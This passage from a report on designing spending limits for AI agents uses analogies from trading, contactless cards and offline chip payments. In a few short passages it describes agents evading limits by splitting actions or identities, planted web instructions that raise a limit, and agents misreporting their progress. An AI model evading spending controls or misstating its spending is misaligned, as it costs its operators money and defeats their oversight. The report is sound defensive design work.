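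By the same reasoning, everyone who queries the same data must share one budget. If two analysts each have a budget of 1 for the same records, they can compare their answers, and the total is 2. A limit that restarts every session is much worse. An agent that uses a budget of 1 in each of five sessions reaches a total of 5, at which the factor is about 148 and the guarantee gives very little protection. The budget also can't refill each day, because the agent keeps the answers it has already received.

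### How widely to count

The natural rule is to count together all actions that contribute to the harm being limited. A spending limit would then count all payments from the same account, and a privacy limit would count all requests for data about the same people, whoever makes them. Counting more narrowly lets an agent avoid the limit by splitting its actions between separately counted groups. Counting more widely has three drawbacks.

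To total an agent's actions correctly, the system has to link identities correctly. Kurady and colleagues note that aliases and multiple accounts make the total inaccurate, and that keeping more history doesn't help if the system assigns it to the wrong person or company. An agent with two identities gets two budgets. If the system mistakenly merges two customers, one of them can run out of budget because of the other's purchases. Linking identities reliably also requires a record of what each person's agents do across unrelated tasks, which is itself sensitive.

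The amount of history a system must store depends on the rule. A budget needs one number for each person or account, and a Chinese Wall needs a list of the datasets an agent has read. Tracing every file to its sources, or recalculating an insurance decision from the original documents, requires far more storage. AWS's gateway keeps only 24 hours of history, so it couldn't enforce the insurer's five-year rule from its own records.

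A limit that counts more actions together also blocks more legitimate work. If thirty employees' agents share one daily total, one agent stuck in a loop can use it up early in the day and stop the other twenty-nine.

Keeping several counts at once can limit this last problem, provided that each purchase counts towards all of them, as in Agent libOS. A company might allow $200 per run, $500 a day per department and $2,000 a day overall. A run stuck in a loop then stops at $200 and leaves its department $300 for the day. If an agent splits a $600 order into three runs of $200, the third run can spend only $100 before the department reaches its limit. An order split between departments could still go through as long as the company's total stayed under $2,000. To catch it, the company would have to compare what the agents bought.

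## What should happen when a limit is reached

The purchasing agent has spent $450 of its $500 budget and proposes a sixth $90 order. A correct ledger shows that the order would exceed the limit, but the company has to choose what happens next from five main options.

| Response | Works best when | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Someone is watching and has time to act | Nobody reads the warning |
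| Slow down | The agent is doing useful work at a high rate | A stuck agent keeps spending |
| Switch to a cheaper method | The remaining steps are routine | The cheaper model makes mistakes that the agent has to pay to redo |
| Ask a person | The answer depends on facts the agent lacks | Nobody answers, or someone approves without checking |
| Stop | The agent is stuck, or its actions are irreversible | Useful work is left half done |

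Many systems combine milder responses with hard stops. TokenOps adjusts a run before halting it, and disk quotas pair a soft limit with a hard one. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing agents during prolonged heavy use and cutting off single sessions that run out of control.

Slowing an agent mainly gives people more time to step in. Suppose an agent spends $60 an hour on model calls, and the gateway cuts its rate to a tenth once the agent has spent $400 of its $500 budget. The last $100 then lasts 16 hours and 40 minutes instead of 1 hour and 40 minutes, long enough for someone to check the agent in the morning. If nobody does, a stuck agent still wastes the same $100.

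An agent that asks a person for approval also needs a fallback in case nobody replies. If it is ordering printer paper, it should stop, since a late order does less harm than an unwanted one. Even a quick reply may not help much, because Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers who see only a short description often approve requests they should refuse.

### Whether hard caps should be the default

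Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that services billed by use should, by default, cut customers off when they reach a budget. Agents make it much easier to start things that cost money, such as hosted applications and calls to paid services. A warning email doesn't help a customer who is asleep while the service runs up thousands of dollars more in charges.

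The objection to a cap is that businesses don't want their applications to fail because of a budget. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023) listed the same drawback in an earlier debate about AWS, along with the difficulty of choosing the right limit. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would probably prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. He suggests that the rest could tick a prominent box to remove the cap and accept responsibility for the charges.

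Willison gives no data on what customers prefer, and the reply won't persuade every business. An online shop that takes $20,000 an hour would lose more from an hour's outage than from that bill, but it has staff who can tick the box. The case for a default rests on customers who never thought about the setting, because a missing cap can cost them far more than an unwanted one. The case is especially strong for agents that work in the background, because pausing them rarely affects anyone outside the company.

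AWS announced spending limits in September 2026, initially for a limited number of customers. They are optional, so they don't meet Willison's demand for a default. AWS sends notifications at 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, then pauses the project when spending reaches it. To make accidental stops unlikely, AWS won't accept a limit below $20 or below its conservative estimate of the month's likely spending, whichever is higher. If a customer's agent has just rented many servers, that estimate rises, and the customer has to shut some down before setting a low limit.

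### A wallet that refills itself

A limit can also trigger a payment that lets the agent continue. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Branden Jenkins, the head of the software company Maxio, paid for coding sessions from a wallet that charged a card $1,000 every time it was empty. Over dinner, he checked a dashboard and found that the weekend's session had cost $1,000.

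A wallet that starts with $1,000 and refills *k* times allows total spending of $1,000 × (*k* + 1), so total spending has no limit unless *k* does. Allowing at most two refills a month would turn the wallet back into a budget, with a limit of $3,000 in the first month.

Churchill (2026) argues in *The token wallet that refilled itself* that automatic refills prevent the one thing that would have stopped an unattended agent, which is the wallet running out. That is right about wallets, but Jenkins's weekend is a poor example. Churchill writes that nobody was watching, whereas Lichtenberg describes Jenkins working with the agent from a phone. The reported bill was also no larger than a single refill, so a hard cap of $1,000 would have allowed it too.

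Jenkins blamed much of the waste on the agent's mistakes and on conversations that drifted as Jenkins kept asking for more of the same. Jenkins was therefore approving the work step by step and still lost track of the total. Many Maxio employees have limits and need approval to exceed them, but Jenkins has no limit.

Churchill also points out that a cap applies equally to $1,000 spent on progress and $1,000 spent going in circles. Churchill's company uses other models to sample each job and end it if it isn't getting closer to completion. Churchill gives no figures on how often these models are correct.

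### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A much costlier example of warnings and limits that didn't block anything comes from automated trading. On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's software divided each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A running count of the shares traded told the software when the customer's order was complete. The count failed through a series of ordinary changes:

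1. In 2003, Knight stopped using one feature of the software but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the running count to another part of the program. Nobody retested the old feature, which now had no working count to stop it.
3. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last. The new code used a switch that had once turned on the old feature.
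4. On 1 August, orders with that switch on reached the eighth server and started the old feature, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the old feature, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares accumulated, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders.

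People could not have enforced the account's limit by hand. Knight ended up with net positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. Together, these positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit almost at once. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, and its figures became inaccurate as trading volume rose. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old feature there too.

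### Capital limits before the order leaves

Knight's failure broke the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate", for each customer and for the broker itself. According to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying most of the findings.

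The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker's controls must reject an order that exceeds a limit before it reaches the market. Sending the order and cancelling it immediately isn't enough, because it might execute first. A broker that trades on several exchanges can set a smaller limit for each one, provided these add up to no more than the total limit. Agent Contracts imposes the same rule on a parent agent that divides its budget among subagents.

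The SEC lets brokers choose their own limits but expects them to justify and keep reviewing them. That is a reasonable answer to the objection that the right limit is hard to find. A company can start with an estimate and revise it, as long as the limit blocks further spending in the meantime.

The rule shows that hard limits are workable even in a business where stopping for a few minutes is expensive. It is weaker evidence that regulators should require them for agents. Knight's orders affected other investors, since they made up over half the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, while an agent that overspends on model calls mostly hurts the company that pays the bill. A rule also doesn't guarantee that a control will work. Knight had reviewed its systems in 2011 and concluded that they complied.

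### Card limits that ask for a PIN

Under the EU's 2018 rules, set out in *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a customer can make contactless card payments of up to €50 each without further checks. After several such payments, the customer reaches a cumulative limit and has to authenticate, typically with a PIN, which restarts the count.

A bank can limit either the total amount or the number of payments, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) confirms that it needn't apply both limits. If it limits the amount, the earlier payments since the last authentication must not exceed €150. The wording leaves out the current payment, so after three payments of €50 a fourth can go through, for a total of €200. If the bank limits the number of payments, it can allow five in a row, totaling up to €250.

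This limit restricts what a thief can spend before having to enter the PIN. It doesn't cap the cardholder's total spending, because a correct PIN allows another series of payments. A company could use a similar rule for its purchasing agent and require an employee to confirm the purchases after every $200 spent. The confirmation would reset the $200 count but not the $500 daily total.

Britain has since relaxed its version. The consumer group Which? reports that from 19 March 2026, banks no longer had to apply the cumulative limit of £300 or five payments. In *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*, Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, says that banks with strong fraud controls can choose their own limits, though it expects most to keep their existing ones for now. Banks must still reimburse customers for unauthorised payments, so a bank that chooses a looser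 limit bears much of the extra risk.

### When the ledger cannot be reached

Sometimes the system can't check the limit because the ledger or the network is down. A system that fails closed refuses the action, and one that fails open allows it. AWS's rate limiter and Anthropic's gateway both fail open by default.

Failing open keeps agents working through a brief fault, but the overspending may itself cause the fault. An agent that makes thousands of calls can overload the ledger that counts them, removing the limit when the company most needs it. Knight's monitoring screen fell behind for a similar reason.

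Chip cards use a compromise. EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022), from the body that maintains the chip-card standard, describes two limits on consecutive purchases made offline, meaning without contacting the bank. The card stores its number of transactions so far and the number at its last online transaction, and the shop's terminal subtracts one from the other. With limits of 5 and 10, for example, the result would determine what happens as follows:

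- Up to 5, these limits don't require the terminal to contact the bank.
- From 6 to 10, the terminal should contact the bank, but can still complete the purchase offline if it has no connection.
- Above 10, the bank may want the terminal to refuse any purchase it can't complete online.

If a payment terminal can't read the card's counters, it treats both limits as exceeded. The bank stores its preferences on the card in advance, including what to do when the terminal can't reach the bank, so the cashier doesn't have to decide.

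Sweden has extended this approach to prepare for longer failures. *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), a memo from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, describes an agreement under which the card's chip holds a cumulative limit in money. The limit should cover at least a week of a household's food, medicine and fuel. The bank bears the risk on each purchase up to a cap of at least 2,000 kronor (about €200), and terminals must try to connect before accepting an offline payment. The limit resets only when the card next completes an online authorisation. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* confirms that the scheme took effect on 1 July 2026.

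An agent's gateway could follow the same rules, with a small offline allowance that the agent can't change. If *k* gateways each have an allowance of *e*, a failure can add at most *k* × *e* to the total. Ten gateways with $20 each could overspend by up to $200. Reserving that $200 from the main budget beforehand prevents the overrun. For irreversible actions, such as deleting records, an allowance of zero is safer.

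### Stopping partway through a task

A hard stop can waste money the agent has already spent. Suppose the purchasing agent spends $380 of its $500 budget on a printer and then needs a $130 cartridge to use it. The check approves the printer but blocks the cartridge, because together they cost $510. If the harness knows that the items belong together, it should reserve money for both before the agent buys either, and refuse both if the total exceeds the budget.

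Other tasks need a reserve for cleaning up, because nobody can predict where they will stop. Let *q* be that reserve, *S* the amount spent, *H* the amount reserved for actions in progress and *r* the most the next action could cost. The system then applies two rules:

> ordinary action: *S* + *H* + *r* ≤ *B* − *q*
>
> clean-up action: *S* + *H* + *r* ≤ *B*

If an agent has a $5 budget for model calls and 30 cents of it is held in reserve, ordinary work stops at $4.70. The reserve pays for saving notes, cancelling unfinished orders and writing a summary for whoever takes over. The company has to list the permitted clean-up actions, or the agent could spend the reserve on continuing its task. The harness should carry out the essential ones itself, since the agent may be the cause of the problem. In the DN42 case, blocking the agent's model calls would have left five rented servers running.

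A pause can also cause permanent losses. When a project reaches its AWS spending limit, AWS stops it and preserves the data, but deletes the data if the customer takes no action for 90 days. An optional control acts about four days before AWS expects the project to reach its limit. It can permanently shut down the most expensive servers, after saving copies of their disks, and delete a customised model, which the customer would then have to retrain. A company should find out what a stop destroys before relying on one, and should save an agent's context outside any container that the system may kill.

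### Outsiders who exhaust the budget

Anyone who can make an agent spend money can use a hard limit to stop it. Suppose a company's support agent has a budget of $500 a day, and an ordinary question costs 5 cents to answer. A hostile user who sends 1,000 questions that cost 50 cents each can shut the service down for everyone else. Sending those questions may cost the user almost nothing, particularly if they trigger long hidden reasoning.

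Adding a smaller limit for each customer is better than removing the cap, which would let the attacker run up an unlimited bill. With a limit of $5 per customer, the attacker needs 100 accounts to use up the $500. This helps only if accounts are hard to create, so the company may also want to limit how quickly new customers can spend or set aside part of the budget for established ones.

The danger is greater when the agent's job is to protect something. An intruder might flood a security agent with false alarms until its budget runs out, then break in. When it reaches its limit, the agent should switch to a cheaper method, such as fixed rules that block suspicious logins, and alert a person. A sudden rise in the agent's spending is also a reason to investigate.

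### Who may raise a limit

An agent can reasonably ask for more money, since it may have found that the task is larger than anyone expected. But if its request alone raises the limit, the limit no longer restrains it. The request could come from instructions planted in a web page, or from an agent that has misjudged its progress, as the agents in BAGEN often did on failing tasks.

Trading rules separate these roles. The SEC's staff say that only the broker providing market access may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. After a limit blocks an order, the broker may raise it if circumstances justify the change, but must follow its supervisory procedures and record the reasons. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, criticises firms that raised limits without approval or failed to reverse temporary increases.

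The person who approves an increase in an agent's limit should be accountable for the money. The request should include spending figures from the ledger, not those the agent reports. AWS lets everyone with access to a project see its spending limit, but only the project's owners can manage it. AWS reactivates a paused project when an owner raises the limit. This protects the limit only if the agent doesn't have an owner's credentials.

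Increases also need a limit. Ten approved increases of $50 would double a $500 budget, although each might look too small to question. The company can cap the total increase per day and require a more senior person to approve anything above that cap.
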